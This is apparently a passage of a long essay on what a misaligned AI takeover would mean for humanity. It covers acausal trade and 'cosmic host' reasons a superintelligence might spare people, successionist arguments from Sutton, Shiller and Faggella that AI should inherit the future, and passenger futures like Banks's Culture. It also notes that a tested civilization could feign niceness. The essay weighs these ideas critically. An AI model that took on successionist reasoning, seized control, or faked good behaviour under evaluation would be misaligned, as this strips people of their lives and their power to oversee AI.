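A stranger proposal is that a civilization in a future where humanity succeeds might use some of its galaxies for whatever a misaligned AI in another future wanted, on condition that the AI spared the humans in its own future. The two could never exchange a message, so each would have to predict what the other would do by reasoning about how the other makes decisions. According to *acausal normalcy*, they would not need to simulate each other, because written arguments or proofs about each other would take much less computation.

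Humanity would have to give up little. If one future in ten goes well, and sparing people takes 10⁻¹⁰ of the machines' resources in each of the other nine, the successful civilization could compensate the machines in all nine with 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its own resources. Christiano thinks people would give up more than a billionth of a universe to survive.

Soares doubts that anyone would make the deal. The successful civilization could use the same galaxies for good lives at home, without having to arrange an exchange. It also would not know which AIs to trade with, since one AI in a hundred might want paperclips and another might want giant gold obelisks. He allows that if the trade were easy enough to arrange, and extra stars added little at home, survivors might secure an asteroid for their counterparts in many other futures. On the figures above, the share of resources they would give up is too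 small to be the main obstacle. Identifying the right AIs and predicting them correctly would be harder. The resources would also come only from futures in which people had solved alignment, so nobody could rely on this trade as a substitute for solving it.

### Other powers that may be watching

Even a selfish superintelligence might spare people if it feared or respected a more powerful being. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that such beings probably exist. He uses "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale, which could be advanced civilizations, other superintelligences, gods, or the operators of a simulation in which humans live. The universe may be infinite or one of many, in which case such beings would exist somewhere. They might share norms, either because advanced minds arrive at similar values or because they coordinate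 by predicting one another.

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working out what these norms require and what reasons it has to comply. If those reasons are a matter of self-interest, it would probably act on them without any moral motive. His subject is what kind of superintelligence people ought to build, so he does not conclude that it would spare humanity. That conclusion would also require that the norms protect a machine's makers and that the host be able to reward or punish the machine.

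Alexey Turchin, who studies existential risks, supplies part of the missing argument in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He asks whether Arnault would kill his mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires to find out. An AI that destroyed its creators might look like an unreliable partner to any other AIs it later met, and sparing them would make it seem trustworthy while using few of its resources. The AI might need millions of years to be sure that it was alone, and by then the matter in human bodies would be an even smaller part of its resources.

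One reader answers that other superintelligences would see humans much like rocks, which cannot negotiate, so killing them would break no agreement. Soares asks why the operators of a simulation would reward kindness when they might equally reward skill, or a universe full of corkscrews. Bostrom thinks his host may care more about how cooperative a new superintelligence is than about what it wants, so the host might accept a misaligned AI that cooperated with its neighbours instead of siding with humans. Sparing humans would take so few resources that caution could still lead the AI to do it, but only if it thinks the watchers are more likely to want humans alive than dead.

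### How good such an outcome would be

Survival with a small share could be a great success for people alive now, but an almost total loss to someone who counts the whole reachable universe. By Bostrom's earlier figures, a single star could support 10²⁵ simulated minds. Split among eight billion people, its computing power would be enough for more than 10¹⁵ minds each.

A commenter on Soares's essay gives rough odds for a misaligned takeover: a 50% chance that it kills more than 99% of people, and a two-in-three chance that in those cases it kills everyone. On those odds, a person alive at the time would have about a 50% chance of surviving, and humanity would have a two-in-three chance of surviving in some form. The commenter later came to think both disasters were notably less likely, but the table uses the original odds for comparison. It also assumes, for illustration, that surviving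 humans receive one galaxy in 4 billion, and that this is nearly as good for them as full alignment.

| Outcome | Value to people now alive | Value in proportion to resources |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned superintelligence | 1 | 0.9 |
| Survival with one galaxy | 0.95 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Average over misaligned takeovers | about 0.48 | about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gain from alignment | about 0.52 | about 0.9 |

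If every misaligned superintelligence were certain to spare everyone, the gain from alignment would fall to 0.05 in the middle column but would still be 0.9, to nine decimal places, in the right-hand column.

The two ways of counting also lead to different choices about risk. Suppose humanity could choose between one guaranteed galaxy and a coin toss for all 4 billion, with extinction if it loses. Someone who values resources in proportion to their amount would rate the coin toss two billion times higher, while most people who want to stay alive would take the single galaxy. Bostrom thinks people's values generally lead them to prefer the safe option, and that they would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

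They also disagree about whether to build superintelligence soon or wait, the same choice as in Bostrom's argument about delay. Nesov argues that humanity could wait a thousand years before building it and still keep far more of the universe than machines would leave it. He suggests that people alive today could have their bodies frozen in the hope of being revived to see the result. One reader declines because he doubts that the revived person would be him. The same doubt applies if a superintelligence scans people and rebuilds them later.

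Both columns leave out any value in what the machines do with the other galaxies. If that were worth even a billionth of the best attainable future, it would count for more in the right-hand column than the entire human share.

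## The view that AI successors could make the future good

Some people look forward to a successor, an AI that takes over the future from humanity and has worth of its own. They expect it to do something worthwhile with the galaxies that humans would never get. The belief that such machines are humanity's rightful heirs is called successionism.

"Successionism" covers claims that need different arguments. Some successionists predict that machines will replace people whatever anyone does. Others think replacement would be good as long as the successor is worthy. A more modest claim, which many people who reject successionism accept, is that some misaligned AIs would matter morally, so losing the universe to them would not be a total loss.

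### Page, Musk and the successionists

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark describes an early argument about this between Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk at a party in California. Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that people should set digital minds free. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that they wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page accused him of being a "speciesist", someone who thinks less of a mind because it is made of silicon.

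Musk has since said more than once that humanity may be only a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He seems to mean this as a forecast, and when he first made the comparison, in 2014, he called the prospect unfortunate.

By 2026, journalists were writing about successionists as a growing subculture and describing an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences, organised by the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that AI should remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella told him that most of the room disagreed. The audience had come to discuss worthy successors, so its opinion is weak evidence of how common the view is. Eminent sympathisers include the cosmologist Martin Rees, whom Faggella interviewed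 in *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Rees believes humanity is a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligent design.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

The roboticist Hans Moravec was predicting in the 1980s that machines would inherit the future as humanity's "mind children". The most prominent recent defender of this prediction is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial, error and reward. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he gives an argument in four steps:

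1. No government or organisation can act for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Since augmented humans count as successors, the argument could be sound even if people with enhanced minds stayed in charge. The fourth step is also ambiguous about whose benefit the resources would be used for. A fund manager may control far more money than any of her clients and still invest it for them, and a superintelligence could control most of the world's resources and use them as people wished. Sutton's four steps don't settle whether it would do so, which is the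 alignment problem.

Sutton encourages people to feel positive about succession by AI, though he does not claim that every succession would be good. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Designed minds could understand themselves and design better ones, and Sutton ranks their arrival among the four great stages of the universe. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) argues that if AI is the inevitable next step, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Inevitability alone doesn't support this conclusion, since few people are proud of ageing, though it has been inevitable so far.

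Sutton thinks people can choose whether to see the machines as their offspring. Patel answers that kinship is not enough, because nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of humans if they expected it to be Nazis. He suggests treating AI as parents treat children, by giving it integrity and honesty without planning its whole life. Sutton doubts that there are values everyone could agree on, but he accepts the comparison and adds that change should be voluntary. He also points out that most people have never had any influence over nuclear weapons or even their own governments, and he develops this point in Faggella's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. That is a fair point about individuals, but it would still be a large change if no human had any influence at all.

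### What would make a successor worthy

Faggella's worthy successor is an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. In particular, he says it must be conscious and able to keep developing new powers and forms, an ability he calls autopoiesis. A machine that felt nothing and made titanium cubes forever would have neither quality. But a conscious and endlessly inventive conqueror might have both, so they don't seem sufficient without some condition on how the successor treats others.

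Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives the most careful philosophical argument for replacement. Shiller starts by assuming that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally important way, including the capacity for love, joy and creativity. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings. Evolution shaped people for survival rather than happiness, so they age, want things they can't have, and are often cruel. Artificial creatures could be kind, wise and permanently healthy.

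Shiller then argues that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations if they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are. He starts from a principle that most people accept, that it is wrong to harm future generations badly for a small benefit now. Suppose a country pollutes for profit, and the pollution also changes who meets whom and therefore which children are born. The people who later suffer from the pollution would not otherwise have existed, so it has not made any of them worse off. If the pollution is still wrong, the reason must be that the country chose a future with less well-being over one with more. In that case, Shiller argues, people have just as much reason to choose a future with more well-being.

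Land, energy and materials are limited, and Shiller argues that the same resources could support artificial lives that are much better than human ones. He concludes that humanity should engineer its own extinction once such lives are possible. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could instead have fewer children than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls replacement "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but does not claim that refusing would be wrong.

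He considers three objections:

| Objection | Shiller's reply |
|---|---|
| Struggle and imperfection give human lives depth. | Designers could give artificial creatures whatever obstacles are good for them. Humans are unlikely to have exactly the right amount of misery by luck. |
| Medicine could perfect humans instead. | Starting again is probably easier than repairing bodies that nobody designed for repair, and human bodies would still need food and space. |
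| Humans add to the world's diversity. | The same resources could support more varied artificial creatures, and a few small human communities could remain. |

The last reply matters more in space than on Earth. One galaxy in 4 billion could support an enormous human population, and leaving it to humans would reduce the successors' share by only a quarter of a billionth. Shiller's argument may still support giving artificial minds most of the universe, but it provides almost no case for human extinction, which would give them so little more.

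Shiller's second assumption also takes alignment for granted. Anyone who can reliably build minds that are "deeply caring, loyal, respectful, wise" has learned to choose what a superintelligence values, so his argument gives no reason to expect a good future from an AI whose goals arose by accident. He allows that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its premises, and says they could reasonably dispute the first assumption, that people could create artificial minds and know they had done so.

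### Moral worth without alignment

Paul Christiano considers accidental goals in his 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* He distinguishes two questions that people tend to confuse, whether an AI is a moral patient (a being whose suffering and happiness matter) and whether it would be good for the AI to get what it wants. For example, a conscious sadist is a moral patient, but it would be bad if he ran the universe.

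Christiano thinks people who welcome any AI descendant are picturing children. As quoted in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he considers it just as realistic to picture "automated PepsiCo spreading throughout the universe" and pursuing some strange equivalent of profit.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* defends a much more optimistic view. It argues that even an automated PepsiCo might consist of conscious beings who enjoy making profits. People already take satisfaction in owning luxury wristwatches, which to an outsider are no more meaningful than paperclips. Misaligned AIs may not have such strange goals anyway, since developers train them on much the same human writing as aligned ones.

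The essay also questions how much good an aligned superintelligence would do. Few humans are total utilitarians, and most would ask the machine for comfort and wealth for themselves and their families. When people do create conscious beings in large numbers, it is mostly to eat them. Whether the machines that serve human consumers were conscious would depend on which kind of machine was cheaper to run, and this would be much the same after a machine takeover. From these premises the essay derives different conclusions for different moral views:

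| What matters most | Is alignment valuable? | Is it worth delaying AI significantly for alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| The total well-being of all minds | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Not clearly |
| The survival of the human species | Yes | Yes |
| People who exist now or soon will | Yes | Much less so, because they would miss the benefits of AI |

The conclusion in the first row would be surprising if it were right, because total utilitarians like those Bostrom addresses have often been the most eager to prevent an AI takeover. It assumes that conscious minds will mostly be a by-product of something else. A critic of the essay expects the opposite, because people with vast wealth and time to reflect might become more altruistic and create good lives on purpose.

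Even a few altruists could make a large difference. Suppose matter used deliberately for good lives produces a thousand times as much value as the same matter used for ordinary production. If people devote only 1% of the universe to good lives, that 1% produces about ten times as much value as the other 99%. Christiano similarly told readers of his essay that if an AI wants some object to exist, and the object happens to be conscious and happy, the value will probably still be negligible, because nobody is trying to make the experience good.

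Optimists can answer that some misaligned AIs would also be altruists, because they would have learned altruism from human texts. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects such systems to think much as people do. He would grant them some control of the future, as he would human children who don't share his exact values, and he regards any general preference for "human values" over "AI values" as largely arbitrary. But people who share power with their children keep their courts and votes for a while, whereas a superintelligence that had taken over would not need to share anything.

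If machines have moral worth, that also complicates the case for controlling them. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that an AI with no morally relevant difference from a human would deserve similar consideration, and that its creators would probably owe it more than they owe a human stranger. Sutton goes further in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, calling it unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) say developers have to avoid two dangers at once, creating AIs that threaten humanity and mistreating AIs that deserve moral concern. If an aligned future depended on trillions of unwilling servants, that would lower *V(aligned)* without making a misaligned future any better.

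### Whether the machines would be conscious

Successors that feel nothing would have no well-being to add to the universe. Rees, in the title of his interview, says people should step aside *if* the machines are conscious. Soares would welcome digital people, but he doubts that an accidental superintelligence would count as one. He is 90% confident that fewer than 1% of random superintelligent systems would be conscious.

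*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* gives two reasons to think AIs could be conscious. First, octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in the two lineages, it can't be a freak accident. Second, many theories explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, not what it is made of. According to global workspace theory, for instance, a mind is conscious of something when it makes that information available to many of its parts at once, which a computer could also do.

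The octopus is decent evidence that nature can produce consciousness in more than one way. But octopuses and humans are both animals with nerve cells, and both evolved to keep a vulnerable body alive, while a data centre has a very different history. Shiller's argument for machine consciousness has a similar limit. He reasons that if engineers reproduced the functions of neurons and connected them in the right way, the result would act like a person, and it would be hard to deny that it had experiences. This is persuasive for a copy of a brain, but much less so for a superintelligence that reaches its conclusions in quite different ways.

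Recent research does not justify confidence that AI systems will or will not become sentient. In *Emotional Alignment*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) write that AI systems with sentience and moral status might arrive soon or never. They propose that developers design AIs so that people's emotional reactions match the systems' actual moral status. This would help with succession, because a machine that talked movingly about its inner life could persuade people to make way for it even if it had none.

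Soares's estimate looks out of step with this uncertainty, though he is guessing about superintelligences with arbitrary goals and not about systems that people design to resemble themselves. Even his figure leaves some room for conscious machines. If 90% of the probability is on a share below 1%, and the remaining 10% could be on any share up to 100%, the average share is at most

*0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109*

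If every conscious system created the best attainable future, *V(misaligned)* could therefore be almost 0.11, slightly above MacAskill's estimate of about 0.05 to 0.1 for a future in which humanity survives. Doubts about whether the machines would be conscious are thus not enough to make a misaligned future worthless. Soares puts the value near zero because he also expects conscious machines to want the wrong things.

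### What conscious machines would want

A conscious machine could be miserable forever, or feel a mild satisfaction each time it finished a titanium cube. It might also be a single mind, with nobody to love or argue with, even if it used as many galaxies as a civilization of ten billion artists.

Successors might have much better experiences than any human. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel asks whether some future beings might deserve priority over humans as humans do over frogs. On a classical utilitarian view they could, if they were capable of vastly more happiness. Such successors might make the future much better, but they would also need goals that lead to that happiness.

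One hope is that AI successors would work out for themselves what is valuable. In an essay published by Forethought in June 2026, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog proposes giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect carefully on morality. The essay argues that if objective values exist, people should follow them even against their own wishes, and that if none exist, reflective AIs would produce an upgraded version of human values. The second half of this argument works only if the AIs start with something like human values, because an AI whose goal was to make cubes might only refine that goal, however long it reflected.

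Some successionists try to avoid the question by valuing something abstract, such as complexity or intelligence itself. *Alignment and succession*, an essay critical of successionism, argues that such measures give absurd results, and one of its readers agrees. For example, a featureless cloud of gas can have very high entropy, but a measure that ranks it above a civilization for that reason is a bad guide to what is valuable. The reader instead defends a more personal kind of succession, in which someone might one day find a particular AI so compassionate and poetic that he preferred it as his descendant to any biological child.

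An unworthy successor could also be worse than no successor. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that if valuable alien life could arise in the galaxies an AI from Earth would settle, a worthless but expansionist AI would do more harm than a nuclear war that ended humanity, because the war would leave those galaxies to the aliens.

### The claims of people alive now

A violent takeover would wrong the people it killed, however happy the machines were afterwards. Shiller and Sutton both accept this, since Shiller rules out force and Sutton wants change to be voluntary. A misaligned superintelligence might not respect either condition, so neither defends the kind of takeover that Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

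A gradual replacement would harm far fewer people, but some would still object. *Why I am not a successionist* compares two ways chimpanzees could be replaced. In one, their descendants evolve into humans. In the other, llamas that the chimpanzees farm for meat become intelligent and good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over. The essay accepts the first and rejects the second, even if the llamas' world contains more well-being. Readers who share this reaction value descent for its own sake, and have to decide whether a mind trained on human writing counts as a descendant.

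In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher thinks AI successors could be our offspring in a sense that matters to people now. On his view, our lives are meaningful partly because lives somewhat like ours will continue after we die, and artificial offspring could provide that continuation. But this is only a reason to create them in addition to having human children.

Scott Alexander takes a middle position in his essay *Should the Future Be Human?* (2024). He could accept a future of AIs if they were conscious, existed as separate individuals, and cared about things like art, science and philosophy, but he thinks none of this is guaranteed. Even if AIs met all these conditions, he would resist a hostile takeover. He imagines an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens are presumably conscious individuals with hopes of their own, and more advanced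 than humans, but he suspects that even Larry Page would want to fight them. Alexander thinks beings have a right not to be killed for their land, so wanting to fight doesn't make a person speciesist, any more than Native Americans were racist for not wanting colonists to wipe them out.

His example separates two reasons for preferring humans. One is that humans are better, which a worthy successor could disprove. The other is that humans are already here and have rights, which remains true however wise or happy a successor is. Someone moved only by the second reason could welcome artificial minds in every uninhabited galaxy. Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"* presents a related idea from Carlsmith, in which a whole wiser civilization that includes AI succeeds present humanity.

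### Comfort and bias

Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, suggests why successionism might spread whether or not it is true. Believing that AI may destroy humanity is painful, especially for people helping to build it. Seeing humanity's replacement by AI as inevitable, or even heroic, removes that tension. Kulveit therefore expects culture to keep producing such ideas, and the more appealing versions to win followers.

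The explanation fits Sutton's advice to feel proud of something nobody can prevent, but it isn't evidence against his four steps, because a comforting belief can be true. Shiller makes the opposite accusation. He thinks attachment to one's own species resembles familiar biases towards one's own sex or race, and that it makes people reject his conclusion too quickly. Both suspicions are reasonable, and are best used as reasons to recheck an argument, particularly when the answer affects a person's career or grandchildren.

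### Alignment first, succession later

Christiano would prefer an aligned AI even if people already knew how to build a misaligned one that would probably be a good successor. An aligned AI keeps the choice open, because it could help people study the question and then build the successor if they still wanted to.

Suppose a successor built today had a 30% chance of creating a future worth 0.9 and otherwise created nothing of value, for an expected value of 0.27. People with an aligned superintelligence could instead spend a thousand years on the question first, which by Ord's figures would put only about one five-millionth of the galaxies out of reach. Waiting would be better if they had more than a 30% chance of eventually creating an equally good future, with or without successors. But they might never hand anything over to successors, out of selfishness or mere attachment to their species,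 and might do little with the galaxies themselves, which weakens the case for waiting.

The comparison also assumes that people can align a superintelligence. If they can't, a good successor might be the best available alternative. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a commentary written partly with GPT-4 on Christiano's essay, describes this as Christiano's plausible "Plan B". Christiano illustrates it with a thought experiment that he calls implausible. People repeatedly simulate the evolution of life on an Earth-like planet until an intelligent civilization appears. They test whether it is "nice", for instance whether it would give a civilization in its own simulations the same chance. If it passes, they show it the real world and hand over control.

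One reader objected that such a civilization would be aligned, since people would choose it for having values they admire. The objection is correct if alignment includes what people would want on reflection. But Christiano uses the word more narrowly, for an AI that is trying to do what its operator wants. The simulated beings would have plans of their own, so they would not be aligned in his sense.

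The tests would be hard to trust, because a civilization that suspected it was in a simulation could pretend to be nice. The procedure could also be cruel. Evolution on Earth involved immense pain, and each rerun might involve as much. If the simulated beings are conscious enough to be worthy successors, the suffering of every civilization that failed the test would matter morally too.

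## The case for humans living as passengers of a benevolent superintelligence

Some people who admire artificial minds would still like humanity to share the future with them. In a passenger future, humans survive and spread through space while AI decides civilization's course. The humans are like holidaymakers on a cruise ship, who choose their meals, friends and excursions but not the route.

A benevolent superintelligence would take people along because it wanted their lives to go well, whereas the machines in Nesov's scenario merely spare them. Successful alignment might lead to a passenger future if people would want one on reflection. A takeover by a machine that happened to be kind could also lead to one.

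### Carrying humans between the stars

Machines would probably have to transport humans as a kind of cargo, whoever gives the orders. A fission rocket that brakes from half the speed of light must start with about a million times the mass it delivers, and human travellers would add to that mass because they need shielding from radiation. At that speed, the hydrogen between the stars strikes a ship like the proton beams that hospitals use to destroy tumours. At a typical Milky Way density of one atom per cubic centimetre, an unshielded person would receive a fatal dose in less than a second.

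A thick plate at the front could stop this beam. Cosmic rays are harder to keep out, because they come from all directions and many carry far more energy. On Earth, about 10 tons of air above each square metre absorb most of them. A spherical cabin 20 metres across would need more than 12,000 tons of shielding for the same protection, so the rocket would weigh about 13 billion tons at launch.

Slower ships avoid some of these problems, but at a tenth of light speed, the nearest star is 42 years away. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is 5 million years away even at half light speed. Time passes more slowly on a fast ship, but the travellers would still experience about 4.3 million years, or more than 170,000 generations.

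| Way of travelling | What the ship carries | Who arrives | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living bodies | Thousands of tons of cabin, supplies and shielding | The travellers or their descendants | Whether a closed habitat can last long enough |
| Embryos | Frozen cells, or genomes stored as data | Children whom machines bring up | Whether machines can replace wombs and parents |
| Scanned minds | Data, and a computer to run it | A copy of each traveller | Whether the copy is conscious, and the same person |

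Frozen embryos weigh almost nothing, but they cannot repair radiation damage, so on a long journey people would travel better as data. A human genome takes up less than a gigabyte. Scanned minds need much more space, but on Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of what diamond can store, a record of the brain connections of everyone alive would weigh at most about 130 grams. A scanned traveller could be inactive for the whole journey and notice no delay. Once the first probe had built a receiver, other travellers could follow as radio signals, which need no fuel for braking.

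### How much say passengers might keep

How humans travel does not determine who is in charge. Scanned minds might have a veto over everything a superintelligence did, while people travelling in their own bodies might have no say even over their own lives.

| People decide | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Tegmark's zookeeper scenario. |
| Their own lives | The AI makes the laws, and people choose their work, friends and beliefs within them. |
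| Local affairs | Communities make most of their own laws, and the AI handles relations between them and expansion into space. |
| Whether to veto plans for the whole | The AI proposes where civilization should go, and humanity can refuse. |

A single veto over the whole civilization would be difficult to use across galaxies. A message to Andromeda takes 2.5 million years, so people spread across several galaxies could not hold a timely vote. They would have to use the veto before the probes left, or each galaxy would need its own.

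In one of Tegmark's scenarios, a superintelligence rules as a benevolent dictator and divides the Earth into sectors with different ways of life. A religious community can enforce its own rules in one sector, while people visit another for a weekend of pleasure. People therefore have some control over their communities as well as control over their own lives.

His protector god is harder to classify. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) describes it as hiding so well that many people doubt it exists. They would probably say they controlled the whole future, though the AI could prevent any choice it disliked.

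### Life in the Culture

The best-known picture of a passenger future comes from the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, whose Culture is an interstellar civilization of about thirty trillion people. Banks (1994) explained how it works in *A Few Notes on the Culture*. Most citizens live on huge ring-shaped habitats called Orbitals, but the largest starships each house millions of people and machines. A very powerful AI, called a Mind, runs each ship much as a brain runs a body. Since ships need no crew, Banks describes the humans on board as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites".

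People in the Culture live well. Most stay young for about three centuries, can switch off pain, and work only if they enjoy it. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, so the Culture exploits neither people nor thinking machines. It has no laws. A murderer is offered treatment, and a machine called a "slap-drone" follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. Up to a tenth of the population may be travelling at any one time, mostly for fun. Some people go into storage and wake once a century to see what has changed.

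The citizens also have more political power than cruise passengers. Anyone can call a referendum, and every human or machine it affects has one vote. Ships and habitats voted independently on whether to fight a major war, and those in the minority declared themselves neutral. But machines usually carry out the decisions, and votes count for less on a ship. Banks writes that even the most arrogant ships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, published in The New Atlantis, describes the Minds as governing the worlds where citizens live.

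People can leave the Culture, but they lose access to its technology. Contact, the organisation that deals with other civilizations, supervises their arrival elsewhere and may interfere later.

Good lives for trillions of people would take very little of the reachable universe. Banks calculates that an Earth's worth of matter could make 1,500 Orbitals, each with room for up to 50 billion people, although he concedes no known material is strong enough to build them. The whole Culture would fit on 600 Orbitals, which would take 40% of that matter.

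Banks's Culture leaves almost all of the galaxy's resources unused. Its thirty trillion people, spread over the Milky Way's hundred billion or more stars, come to at most 300 per star, whereas Bostrom thought a star could support 10 billion. Banks doubts that any self-respecting AI would want to fill the universe with copies of itself, because it would find the idea boring. But if value grows in proportion to resources, the passengers' comfort would matter far less than what the superintelligence did with the other stars.

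The novels can't show that such a society would work. Banks suggests that readers may struggle to accept humans without greed, stupidity or bigotry. He says the Culture's formation was troubled but doesn't tell that story, and a real civilization would have to get through that period first. He also takes alignment largely for granted. The Culture's AIs are built by other AIs to want to live, to be curious and to enjoy their own thoughts, though he allows that real AIs might refuse to have anything to do with people. Even in the Culture, a few AIs turn out badly and must choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile.

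### Whether people need to steer

One argument for a passenger future is that most people have never steered civilization, and many have lived well. A nurse with one vote among forty million may have close friends, a happy family and work she loves, and none of these depends on her changing the course of history. Expansion into space would make her vote count for even less. In a democracy of thirty trillion people, nearly everyone would be a passenger even without a superintelligence in charge.

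People who have little power alone can have a great deal together. Rulers have always needed soldiers, workers and taxpayers, who could strike, revolt or vote them out. A nurse may live well partly because her government fears losing the votes of people like her. A superintelligence that needed nobody's labour would have no such fear, so it would treat her well only if it wanted to. People have lived good lives without steering civilization, but only under rulers who needed at least some of the people they ruled.

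### What superhuman management could remove

A benevolent superintelligence might offer people so much that they would gladly accept losing control. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He supposes that rejuvenation would give everyone the death rate of a healthy young adult in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, compared with the 40 years an average person has left now.

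If *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises the life expectancy of people now alive when

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any risk below 97%, but the result depends heavily on defeating ageing. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, who would lose everything in a catastrophe. Even counting only people now alive, many of his calculations favour developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

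This is a strong argument for using superintelligence in medicine but a much weaker one for letting it govern, because a machine could find the cures and leave people to run the hospitals. Bostrom also expects superintelligence to help prevent war, partly by advising leaders and helping them coordinate, and leaders could accept that help without giving up their power. The case for AI rule is stronger where one group can endanger everyone else, for example by building a weapon in secret, because that group may ignore advice.

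Poverty would also be hard to remove for good without some control over people's lives. Suppose ageing stopped and the population grew by 1% a year. In about 5,100 years there would be enough people to put 10 billion around every star in the reachable universe, but they could not have spread that far, since even light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. However much the AI produced, the average share would eventually shrink unless people had fewer children. The Culture controls its population by custom, with each person expected to give birth to one child. If the custom failed, a benevolent AI would have to choose between limiting births and letting people become poor.

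### What to do when nothing needs doing

Long and comfortable lives might still feel pointless. Banks thinks people hate feeling useless as well as feeling exploited, and the citizens in his novels rely on Contact's good works to feel useful indirectly. In Watson's *«L'humain pourrait tirer profit de l'IA pendant des milliers d’années»*, a Swiss interview, Bostrom says that many people base their self-esteem on contributing or caring for others. If AI surpassed them at everything, they would lose that source of self-esteem.

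In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls such a world "post-instrumental" because no practical purpose in it requires human effort. Most earlier utopias still had sickness and scarcity but handled them better, as Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains.

Losing paid work is the easier part of the problem. According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom thinks a society could prepare people for leisure by teaching them to enjoy activities such as conversation, art, sport and nature. But a superintelligence could also remove the practical reasons for many leisure activities. Nobody would need to run or study if tiny robots could exercise people's bodies while they slept and an AI could edit knowledge straight into their brains, and robots might be better parents than humans are.

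Bostrom's first answer is that life could be extraordinarily rich in other ways. People with enhanced minds might experience far more beauty and pleasure than anyone can now. They could also have what he calls artificial purpose, for example by taking on a difficult and absorbing challenge set by an AI. Marathon runners already do something similar when they train for months to cover a distance they could travel by bus in an hour.

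Hammerton explains that such lives would lack meaning on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, because a meaningful life has to produce something of value and people in a post-instrumental world could no longer do so. Bostrom asks why it would not be enough to be a good person who loves and appreciates what is good. In an interview with Coda Story, he compares the future to a fully automated Disneyland, which would still need children to enjoy it.

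People might also change their own minds so that they never felt useless. Bostrom cites Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which a man called Peer rewires his brain to delight in carving chair legs and then carves hundreds of thousands of them. His life is boring even though he never feels bored. He is like Yudkowsky's mind without boredom, except that he chose to be that way. A benevolent superintelligence would have to decide whether to let people make that choice.

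Hammerton finds Bostrom's discussion effective but unfinished. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for a lack of meaning but offers no way to weigh one against the other. He also does not systematically defend his theory of meaning against its rivals.

Machines would make human effort redundant because of what they could do, even if people kept full control of them. Governing might be an exception, because people who had the final say would still have decisions to make. Passengers would lose that job too, though in a civilization of trillions very few people could ever have held it.

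### Guardrails, and whether a returned choice is real

The superintelligence need not make every decision. Soares finds it entirely plausible that an aligned one would set up some guardrails to prevent disasters and then hand many choices about the future back to humanity. People might decide, for example, what new kinds of mind to create or become.

The guardrails might resemble those of Tegmark's benevolent dictator, which forbids people to harm others, make weapons, evade surveillance or build a rival superintelligence, and leaves each sector to make its other laws. Enforcing even these few rules would mean watching everyone, because a small group could build a weapon or an AI in secret.

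Someone would also have to choose the guardrails. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking well. But its designers would choose its original motives, and it might later be unstoppable. An AI with slightly wrong motives might set the guardrails so narrowly that people had little left to decide.

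Even with generous guardrails, a superintelligence could take back the choices it leaves to people, but that power alone would not make those choices unreal. The British Parliament gave the Scottish Parliament power over schools and could legally take it away, yet Scottish politicians decide how to run them. They can rely on this partly because many voters would be furious if the British Parliament intervened. A superintelligence would have no voters to fear, so people could rely only on its values to preserve their choices.

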